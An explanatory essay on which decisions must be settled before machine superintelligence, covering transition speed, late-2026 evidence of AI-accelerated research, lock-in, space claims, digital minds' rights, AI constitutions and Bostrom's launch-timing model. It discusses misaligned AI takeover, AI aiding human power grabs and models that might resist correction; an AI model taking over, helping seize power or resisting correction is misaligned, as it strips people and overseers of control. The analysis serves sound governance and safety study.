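# Which decisions must be settled before machine superintelligence: timing, openness, control and early safety research

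## What the transition is and who would be making the decisions

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, though several companies are trying. If they succeed, the world may change a great deal in a short time, and some decisions made just before or during that time would be very hard to undo. These decisions include who controls the first such systems, how much risk a developer accepts to have them sooner, and how much of its work the developer publishes.

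Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can, and is the stage before superintelligence. Writers draw the line between the two in different places, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), does not draw one because its argument does not depend on it. Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above. Just as hikers can prepare for the cloud without knowing at which step they will enter it, people can prepare for AGI without knowing exactly where it begins.

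The transition is the period from when AI does most AI research to when superintelligence is widely used. Launch means putting AGI or superintelligence into full use, which a developer may do some time after becoming able to build it. Bostrom treats launch as a single event, though he acknowledges that it may really be a long series of partial releases. This simplification makes the arithmetic tractable but obscures the fact that a company can use a model for its own research months before anyone outside has seen it.

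### The control problem and the political problem

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishes two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people empowered by such AI to use it for the common good.

Suppose a company solves the control problem and builds a superintelligence that does exactly what its chief executive asks. The chief executive then asks for compromising material on every regulator, a majority in the legislature and an automated police force that answers to one person, and the system delivers all of it. The system has worked as designed, but almost everyone has lost their say in the future. Solving the control problem may even make this political problem worse, because an AI that sometimes disobeys is a poor tool for a would-be dictator.

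### Why the transition might be fast

AI research is intellectual work, so AI that is good enough at it can speed up its own improvement. In the extreme case, an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself* and adds that it has not happened and is not inevitable.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest argument that a fast transition would follow. According to the paper, the world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends increase the number of AI "researchers" of fixed ability that the world could run about 25-fold a year, or by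 2,400%, which is 600 times the human growth rate. This barely affects total research effort while AI does only a very small share of it, but once AI effort rivals human effort, the total grows at roughly the AI rate.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in their model and calculate that a century of technological progress in ten years would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade, a little under one doubling a year. Their conservative case assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI sets off no self-sustaining improvement of its own software. Even then, research effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold over the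 decade. The argument would therefore hold even if research effort grew much more slowly, and it does not depend on recursive self-improvement.

Progress would be faster still if AI started improving its own software in a self-sustaining way. This requires each doubling of research effort to at least double software performance, many times over. Otherwise the gains shrink with each generation. The first generation of AI researchers might double the ability of the next, which then manages only a factor of 1.5, and the acceleration eventually stops. Based on past efficiency gains, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate about even odds that self-improvement would sustain itself.

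One objection is that research needs laboratories, drug trials and particle accelerators as well as thought. They reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly while slower fields lag, and that abundant AI labour would get far more out of each experiment. Even after allowing for a further tenfold increase in effort to overcome these obstacles, they think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. The reply is only partly convincing, because a century's worth of progress made up largely of theorems and software would be unlike the century that brought penicillin and the atomic bomb, and might change daily life less than the phrase "a century in a decade" suggests. The estimate also assumes that cheaper AI computation is equivalent to more researchers, which is true only once AI can do nearly all of a researcher's job.

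Speed matters because people don't deliberate faster when technology advances faster. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier. This is partly why MacAskill and Moorhouse deny that people can leave every problem to later superintelligence.

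### Why it might be slower

Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds an explosion of this kind credible but thinks it probably will not happen. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded on 2 July 2026 that much depends on how AI progress happens. It may be mostly hill climbing, which means making small changes to present designs and keeping whatever works better. Current models may be able to do that, and then growth could be explosive. But progress may depend on rare ideas, such as getting intelligence out of networks of simple units, and models have not yet shown that they can produce comparable ideas. Ord also expects a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) to make at least one blatant error in each hour of conversation, so he wonders how far to trust reports that such models are useful in research.

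He also told Wiblin that a system that became superintelligent inside a data centre would resemble a brilliant new graduate. It would be the best entry-level applicant for any job, but would lack what people learn over 30 years in a trade. Reaching senior-level performance might take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool their experience, but they couldn't gain experience from events that hadn't happened yet.

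That is a good argument against a quick transformation of the economy. It is weaker against a quick transition inside the laboratories, because AI research is the only trade for which developers hold all the workplace records, and most of its experiments run on computers. Research in a few companies might therefore advance quickly while the world outside looked much as before. That should worry anyone who expects visible change to push governments into acting in time.

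Surveys of AI researchers leave the timing uncertain. Grace and colleagues asked thousands of them, in 2022 and again in 2023, when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Ord, the forecast dates came about 30% closer in that one year, but the 80% probability range for the pooled answers still stretched from years to centuries.

### Where things stood in late 2026

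AI was doing a large and fast-growing share of developers' research under human supervision, according to the developers' own figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and Claude did not operate fully autonomously on any measured part of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its AI agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing the code that serves models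 to users (25%). On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Forecasts varied widely. After METR's November report, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Ord gives a median of 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2038 for himself and 2045 for Ege Erdil, each for a somewhat different threshold, and Ord's 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

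METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI's help with research was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for the company's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the scores cover three internal models better than any the public had seen. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

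These numbers are less certain than they look. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and draws mostly on tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, reports the concern that the real cause may be spending on computing power, which is growing even faster than capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, which answers part of that concern. Some acceleration looks likely, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of how much of it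 comes from AI.

Even Anthropic had trouble telling whether it had reached the threshold in its own safety policy, which is set at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company judged that its models had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A rule that takes effect at a measured threshold is hard to apply when the people with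 all the data cannot tell whether they have reached it.

### Who decides, and for whom

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of an AI disaster depend on what the builders and the societies that govern them do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice throw. That seems right, so it is worth asking what each of them can decide.

Company leaders currently make more of these decisions than anyone else. They choose when to train a model, how long to test it, whether to use it in their own research and how much to tell the public, but they cannot make these choices for their competitors. In one of the voluntary delays of 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic on 30 November to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times noted that the same post recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

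A government can turn such choices into law for every developer on its territory, but not for developers abroad. It can require reports, carry out inspections, set waiting periods or forbid a project, and OpenAI itself wants laboratories to be required to publish signs of recursive self-improvement. In the United States, the Trump administration has instead encouraged the companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

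Only states acting together could decide that nobody builds superintelligence for now. Ord told Wiblin that the United States and China could eventually agree on this, and that people who call such a deal impossible to verify have mostly given the question less than a day's thought. During the Cold War, each superpower sawed bombers in half on the runway so that the other's spy planes could see the pieces. Ord suggested that states might similarly destroy AI chips in matched numbers.

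Whoever decides also has to settle whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist regardless of the choice count. Delay then does serious harm, because about 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, and superintelligence might prevent many later deaths. On the impersonal view, the interests of possible future people count too, whether or not they will ever exist. A few years' delay then matters little compared with even a small change in the probability of a catastrophe that would leave no later generations.

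## Which problems can be left to superintelligence and which cannot

Many people who expect superintelligence would leave most of the world's problems for now, because they expect it to be far better at solving them. Similarly, someone with a very long calculation to run may do best to wait for next year's faster computer. Which choices people have to make before superintelligence arrives depends on how many problems can wait.

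In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the case for deferring almost everything, in order to argue against it. Call a superintelligence aligned if its designers have solved the control problem, and misaligned if they haven't. The argument then goes:

1. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and humanity's other problems will stop mattering.
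2. If superintelligence is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems.
3. So alignment is the only problem that needs work now.

They accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand helps patients only until the AI arrives, after which its output far exceeds hers. But they think many problems are different, and most of their replies concern the second premise. That premise holds only if the help arrives in time, if the people who control it want to use it on these problems, and if nothing done earlier would have improved the result.

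### If superintelligence is misaligned

The first premise is the more secure of the two. If a misaligned AI kills everyone, a space treaty will make no difference. But a takeover could have other outcomes. An AI that disobeyed its makers but cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth and use only the resources beyond the solar system, according to *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works. A crueller AI might run simulations of its enemies being tortured. So work on which values an AI should have could help even if attempts to control it fail. It's hard to say how much, because developers who cannot get an AI to obey them may also fail to give it decent second-best values.

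The premise also holds only if the other problems don't affect whether alignment succeeds, and some of them probably do. An AI that could lawfully own property and earn wages would have less to gain from seizing power, but one with too many freedoms would find seizing power easier. A government that postponed the question of AI rights until engineers had solved alignment might therefore be postponing part of the work needed to solve it.

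### Problems that arrive before the help does

AI may become able to cause a problem before it becomes able to solve it. For example, systems that write persuasive falsehoods for any audience could damage public debate before anyone has systems able to govern them. AI may also make engineered pathogens easier to design before it makes them easier to stop.

Power grabs by people are the most troubling case. A small group might use AI of middling ability to take complete control of a country or a company. Even if superintelligence came later and were perfectly aligned, it would be aligned with that group, and nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because an AI's task is easier when it is helping willing humans who already hold some power. That seems right. The deferral argument is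 weakest here, because power grabs by people are a case of the political problem, which alignment doesn't solve.

Sometimes people can delay a problem instead of rushing to solve it. For example, states could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for now, and later use superintelligence to work out how settlement should go. This still leaves the question of how to settle space to superintelligence, but somebody has to negotiate the delay first.

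### Chances that pass early

Other problems arise late, but the chance to address them comes early, partly because early decisions set precedents. For example, states are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which may affect how many drones those states build once AI can produce them in vast numbers.

Some work is also slow in ways that intelligence can't fix. Treaties take years to negotiate, partly because each government has to win over its public and legislature. A minister who first hears of an intelligence explosion during one will have little time to learn the background and will have to rely on what she already believes. Political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last for years, and finding a replacement can take months, so whoever holds power when a fast transition begins may well hold it until the end. Machine learning researchers can currently influence who holds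 power by choosing whom to work for, but they will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

Deferring decisions to superintelligence may not help even if it eventually tells people the best way to arrange things, because lack of knowledge is often not what holds them back. Researchers have known for decades of voting methods that work better than giving each voter a single choice and electing whoever gets the most votes. Forethought points out that hardly any major institution has adopted them, because a new voting method changes who holds power. Superintelligent advice on constitutions could go unused for the same reason.

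### What the help is like and who gets it

Even someone who plans to leave every problem to superintelligence has a stake in how well it helps, and early work can affect that in several ways.

Early preparation can make AI's help available sooner. AI learns a skill sooner if people have already gathered good data and written well-posed questions for it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that gaining even a few months could be enormously useful when events move so quickly. Preparation can also remove obstacles to using that help. As of March 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best public models. Officials may also distrust advice they dislike. They could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet they choose advisers largely for loyalty, acquaintance and shared ideology, and there is no obvious reason they would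 treat an AI adviser differently.

The adviser's character also matters. Two AIs could both be aligned, in the sense of doing what their designers intended, even if one might plan a politician's re-election at the public's expense and the other might refuse, or at least question the plan. They could also differ in whether they flatter their users or argue with them. If only the leaders of a few companies have such an adviser, everyone else will struggle to hold them to account, and making the adviser more intelligent later will not correct that.

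These replies refute the claim that alignment is the only problem worth working on, but they don't show which other problems to work on. Advocates of almost any cause can say that time to act on it is running out. We can judge such claims better if we separate some ideas that people often confuse.

### Irreversibility, lock-in and option value

A decision is irreversible to the extent that undoing it later would be difficult or impossible. Publishing a model's weights is almost completely irreversible, since nobody can call back the copies.

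Lock-in is broader and covers any state of affairs that is very unlikely to change for a very long time, whether because nobody can change it or because nobody with the power to change it wants to. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) emphasizes the second case. A ruler who could free his subjects at any time has still locked in their subjection if he has made sure that neither he nor any successor will ever want to free them.

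In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty about it before that time and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. They prefer this to the definition in *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on risks to humanity's survival, where lock-in means that key aspects of the future have become almost impossible to change. Ord's definition leaves unclear for whom change is almost impossible, which is a problem when the world contains AI systems built to dislike certain changes. Riedel had earlier used a narrower definition, which *What is lock-in?* lists alongside several others. Under that definition, values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they never change. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

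Under the definition based on uncertainty, lock-in oddly includes both human extinction and a wise society settling on good values after a thousand years of thought. The definition also usefully makes lock-in a matter of degree. *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives a rough guess that the variance in how good the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

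Option value is what a decision-maker gains by being able to choose later, with better information. Suppose a government is considering a permanent rule for dividing the resources of space. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is good, worth +10 on some scale, and a 40% chance that it is bad, worth −10. Having no rule is worth 0. Adopting the rule now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the government could wait until it knew which kind of rule this was, it would adopt only a good one, and the expected value would be 0.6 × 10 = 6. The option value is the difference, 4. In general, for two choices A and B whose values are uncertain,

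option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what one expects from choosing after learning the truth, and the second is what one expects from choosing now.

But somebody might permanently seize the resources during the wait, an outcome worth −10. If the probability of this is p, waiting is worth 6(1 − p) − 10p, or 6 − 16p, which is better than adopting the rule at once only if p is below 25%. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic ones, keeping an option open would still be worth a lot when there is much to learn and little when somebody else is likely to close it.

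Importance, irreversibility and urgency are different properties of a decision. A choice is important if its possible outcomes differ greatly in value, and urgent if the chance to influence it will pass before better help arrives. A cure for cancer is important, but people who fail to find it this year can find it next year. Burning the only copy of a dull novel is irreversible but matters little. Tonight's vote on an annual budget is urgent, but it is easy to correct the following year. Of the three properties, only urgency is a direct reason not to defer a decision. Irreversibility makes mistakes worse, which is a reason to be careful, but that sometimes means acting early and sometimes means not intervening.

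### How AI could make institutions last

All this matters more if decisions made in the next few decades can last. Although empires fall and constitutions drift, Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. The institution would need to remember the goal, stay loyal to it and fend off interference.

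Memory is the easiest part. A written constitution preserves its authors' words but not their judgement about cases they never imagined. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that had discussed many borderline cases with the founders, and consult it about new ones. Keeping copies in different places would protect the mind from an earthquake or a fire. If each copy runs on a separate machine, the machines make errors independently, and the institution accepts the majority result, the chance of a wrong result falls exponentially as the number of copies rises. The number of copies needed to run a calculation of w steps reliably therefore grows only in proportion to the logarithm of w.

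Loyalty is harder. Human officials have desires of their own and are eventually replaced when they die. AGI officials need not die, and their makers could test them in thousands of simulated crises before giving them any power. They would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might shift their values. To guard against this, the institution could restart an original copy that had learned nothing since its creation, explain the situation and ask for its verdict. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them debate. More extreme measures would be to forbid any philosophy that could change the institution's values, or to halt technological progress altogether.

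The argument about interference assumes an institution that starts with unchallenged military and economic power. Such an institution could build loyal AGIs in far greater numbers than its opponents and watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

Loyalty is the weakest part of the argument, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, because they cannot show that their methods would exclude every source of drift. They claim only that somebody could build such an institution, not that anyone will. Ageing may also have done less to limit past regimes than people assume. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that, without ageing, the average dictator would have ruled for only about four years longer. If so, rivals and rebels usually end regimes, and the argument depends heavily on the assumption of unchallenged power.

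Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, grants that competition between societies could keep the world changing and prevent lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill mixes up a world takeover by an immortal power with fixed values and a process in which nobody takes over but competition among many parties gradually selects the fittest values. This distinction matters in practice because laws against coups and monopolies might prevent a takeover but would do little to stop values from evolving under competition.

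But a regime would not need all this technology at the start. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a world government that can initially secure its position for only ten years. It uses those ten years to secure the next 20, those 20 to secure another 40, and so on, which the essay calls "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come well before anyone can make an institution permanent, and a measure that looks modest and temporary may be the first step towards lock-in.

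### A test, with some easy cases

These distinctions suggest four questions to ask about any problem that someone wants to settle before superintelligence arrives:

1. Does it matter a great deal how the problem turns out?
2. Will the last good chance to influence it pass before AI can help, or before people are willing to use that help?
3. Would a mistake be hard to undo?
4. Do people know roughly what they should be aiming for?

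If the answer to question 1 or question 2 is no, the problem can wait. If both answers are yes and mistakes are easy to undo, people should act now and correct mistakes as they go. If mistakes are hard to undo, people should settle the matter only when they know what to aim for. If they don't know, they should look for a step that keeps the choice open.

The search for new drugs matters a great deal, but it fails question 2 because AI can later find the drugs that chemists miss today. The rules for testing drugs may pass it. Trials on patients take time however intelligent their designer is, and changing the law on them takes longer, so a health ministry that expects many more candidate drugs might reasonably start revising its approval process now.

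Nanotechnology could let machines place molecules exactly where their designers want them. Such machines could print medicines and computer chips, but also artificial pathogens against which the immune system has no defence, and a mistake could be irreversible. Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, because it will probably arrive late in the intelligence explosion, when much better help is available. They would like a few people to build up expertise in case it affects other problems. Grave and irreversible problems can therefore wait if the help comes first, which it might not if nanotechnology arrived early.

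### Claims to resources in space

Space settlement may need attention before superintelligence arrives, because the first to claim resources in space could gain a lasting advantage. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country or company that built its industry in space could outgrow all its rivals without attacking them. Beyond the solar system, the first settlers of a star might keep it forever if star systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think they are. They calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. All of this depends on technology that nobody has, and the claim about defence is conjecture. But a superintelligence might develop the technology quickly, and the default rule would then be what Forethought calls "seizers keepers",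 where whoever takes resources first keeps them.

The chance to influence the rules for outer space may also end soon. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected states to make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Question 4 is the difficult one, because nobody knows how to divide up the stars. Equal shares for everyone alive would leave out future generations and any digital people. An auction would give most of space to whoever was rich at the time. Writing either scheme into a treaty now would be foolish. It's much easier to defend a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything there. Forethought suspects that such a clause would meet little resistance today, when hardly anyone wants to go. It also suggests a rule that takes effect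 only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

Resources inside the solar system need attention sooner, because companies already hope to mine asteroids and the United States takes a permissive view of private extraction. Rules written for small mines could end up governing very large ones. But most of the people who negotiate these rules think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years, so they don't discuss it. A clause covering such expansion would be easy to pass if nobody took it seriously, but a superpower with a fleet of probes may later have little trouble ignoring it.

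### Legal standing for digital minds

AI systems may eventually have experiences and interests that matter morally, but there is no agreed way to tell whether they do. The legal options range from treating them as property, as the law treats software, to giving them the same rights as humans. Either extreme could be a disaster. If AI systems were property, companies might create vast numbers of suffering beings and work them without limit. Equal rights would include the vote, and because digital minds can copy themselves, those that did so fastest would decide elections.

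MacAskill said on 80,000 Hours, Wiblin's interview programme, that although he is a moral philosopher he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. That would be a strong reason to defer the question if nothing changed in the meantime, but people are likely to get used to owning AI systems and living off their work, and they won't want to stop. The AI systems may not complain, since companies can train them to enjoy servitude or to deny that they feel anything, whether or not they do. People have usually profited from unfamiliar beings before they debated those beings' interests, as the history of factory farming shows.

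Giving digital minds too little protection or too much would be hard to undo, though not equally hard. A legislature can later extend or withdraw a narrow protection, but if it gave the vote to a billion digital minds, it would need their votes to take it back. So the test favours leaving political rights until later and starting with modest rules, such as letting an AI leave a conversation or be shut down if it asks, requiring developers to build minds that can state their interests accurately, and forbidding anyone to simulate a living person without consent. Property rights and wages fall between the two in difficulty, since they would give AI systems some peaceful way to pursue their goals but also real power.

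### The written rules for an AI's character

AI companies already write down how their models should behave. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the best-known example, Anthropic's constitution for Claude. It is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it directly in training. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. According to the legal publication Lawfare, company employees write most of these texts, with some outside consultation.

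An AI's character matters most in rare situations. For example, a president might order a military AI to do something that may violate the constitution. Someone has to decide beforehand how sure the AI must be of a violation before it refuses. An AI that refuses to help with a power grab would protect people before a superintelligence is available to do so. States might also find it easier to make treaties about AI systems if they could verify how those systems would behave.

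So the matter is important and urgent, but for now it is also easy to reverse. *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces Claude's constitution and could rewrite it tomorrow, with nobody outside able to stop it. This is a fair criticism of the company's power, but under the test it also counts as evidence of reversibility, because the company can use the same power to correct its mistakes. The sensible course is to write good rules now and revise them often, while making it harder for one person to change them in secret.

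The rules may become harder to change. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) gives path-dependence as one reason to start early. Users come to expect a certain kind of assistant, and models help to train their successors. An error in the rules for today's model could reach a system that is much harder to correct.

It might therefore be wise to specify how an AI should reason about moral questions instead of giving it all the answers. Forethought argues that an AI with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning may correct its own mistakes, whereas one given a slightly wrong moral view will tend to keep it. But companies want predictable products, and an AI that revises its own ethics is alarming if its developers might need to shut it down. Forethought concedes that this trade-off could be serious. Until people can check an AI's reasoning much better than they can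 now, the case for a model that accepts correction looks stronger.

### Deciding in ignorance

Questions settled early are settled with less knowledge than people will have later. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that nobody really knows what the world will look like after AGI, and that a space treaty signed now could be worse than one written with the help of superintelligence. The early treaty might also block the better one, so on this view people who try to prevent lock-in may cause it.

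This is a strong objection, and the record of existing space law supports it. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies". Its drafters understandably focused on the Moon, because that was where rockets were going. It is still unclear which private uses of space resources the treaty allows. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the main challenges of the following century, however hard they tried.

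On a more hopeful version of the objection, if people stay in control at each stage as AI improves, those who face these questions later will be wiser and better informed, and they won't throw away the future because of some accident in how they got there. But an early power grab could leave very few people in control. Postponing a decision also doesn't keep it open if others can settle it first. With the invented figures used above, waiting was better than adopting a doubtful rule only if the chance of a seizure of power was below 25%.

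Most proposed responses are meant to provide the protection of an early rule without making it permanent. In the same example, suppose that the rule prevents a seizure and that, if it proves bad, there is a probability r that people will repeal it before it does any harm. Its expected value is then 2 + 4r. If r is 0.5, the rule is worth 4, and waiting is better only if the chance of a seizure is below 12.5%. A review clause can therefore make even a doubtful rule worth having, but whether it does depends on r.

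A temporary ban is the simplest of these measures. It suits cases where people know what they want to prevent but not what they want instead, as with settling other stars. But a ban restrains only those whom an enforcer can catch and punish, and a strong enforcer may be reluctant to step down. The surveillance needed to stop secret launches or laboratories could also help it stay in power, so a ban meant to last ten years could become permanent.

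Expiry dates put the burden of proof on those who want a law to continue. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The best modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first terms were temporary. Forethought recommends the same approach for AI rights, space resources and perhaps the governance of any national or international AGI project.

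An expiry date set in calendar years may come too late if technology speeds up. If a century's worth of technological progress happens in a decade, a 20-year law will have to last through two centuries' worth. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire once the world's computers had done a certain amount of computation. Suppose the limit is the amount they would do in 20 years at today's rate. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, they will reach it in a little over three years. Faster growth in computing would then bring an earlier review, but legislators would have about three years to reconsider the law instead of the 20 they had expected.

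An expiry date protects against the founders' mistakes, but it also leaves the decision to whoever is powerful when the treaty expires. In Intelsat's later negotiations, states could still refuse one another. If one state has superintelligence by the time a treaty comes up for renewal, it may let the treaty lapse. An expiry date would be a mistake for a few rules, such as a ban on any one person seizing the government.

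The most ambitious reply is the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill both favour. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* describes Ord's view that humanity has been in a period of great danger since 1945, with a one in six risk of extinction this century. Once people have reduced such risks to almost nothing, they should stop and think about what to do with the future before acting on any grand plan. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* explains that supporters would hold off from transhumanist enhancement in the meantime, to avoid prejudging the outcome.

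Taking time to think before choosing a long-term future is attractive because people need to agree on very little beforehand. They only have to accept that it would be better to think first, and can leave open what a good future looks like. But someone has to keep the peace in the meantime, and stop anyone from rushing to settle space or redesigning their children to share their opinions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral argument. That would be a kind of lock-in, and whoever chose the approved sources would have great influence over the result. Finnveden and colleagues add that a small group could run the same process for itself, gradually deciding what it wanted while everyone else had no say.

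It's also unclear why the reflection should be long. If aligned superintelligence exists, it could work through the arguments in a few days, and people would want to know why they were still waiting. One answer is that people need time to understand an argument and accept it for themselves, and perhaps need new generations to grow up without the old prejudices. But if the pause on enhancement included treatments for ageing, the people who began the reflection would die and be replaced by those new generations. Anyone who hoped to see the results would then have a strong reason to vote against the reflection.

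## How long to wait for more safety: a model of the launch date

Nobody can undo a launch, so waiting has option value here too. Developers who wait may learn to make superintelligence safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom builds a series of models of this trade-off to find which launch date would give the people now alive the most life, leaving out future generations.

Bostrom compares the choice to heart surgery. A patient with badly diseased arteries can have a bypass, which may kill him on the operating table, or go without and probably die of the disease later. He can also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas people without superintelligence still grow old and die.

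### Now or never

In the simplest model there are two choices, launching today and never launching. Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average living person 40 more years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

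(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people would gain from superintelligence. If it gave them 60 more years of life instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

The 97% means only that launching at any lower risk, even 96%, beats never launching. It isn't an estimate of the risk or a recommendation to launch at 96%. This model leaves out the option of waiting, and if a few years of research would bring the risk down to 10%, launching at 96% would be a terrible choice.

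The figure is also an average. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected fraction of people the launch kills. Few people would vote for a launch that was certain to kill 95% of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years, but on that reading it would count as an improvement, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 70.

### Choosing a date

The next model allows waiting. It needs six symbols:

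- t is the number of years from now until launch.
- m₀ is the background hazard, the yearly rate at which people die before launch. A life expectancy of 40 years makes it 1/40, or 0.025.
- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a yearly fall of 10% gives r = 0.105.
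- E(t) is the number of years that the average living person can expect if the launch happens at time t.

The risk at time t is then p₀e^(−rt), and

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the number of years that people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow if it does.

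To find the best date, take the derivative of E(t) with respect to t:

E′(t) = e^(−m₀t) − (m₀/m₁)e^(−m₀t) + (p₀(m₀ + r)/m₁)e^(−(m₀ + r)t).

Setting this to zero and multiplying by m₁e^(m₀t) gives

p₀(m₀ + r)e^(−rt) = m₀ − m₁,

and solving for t gives the best launch date,

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today.

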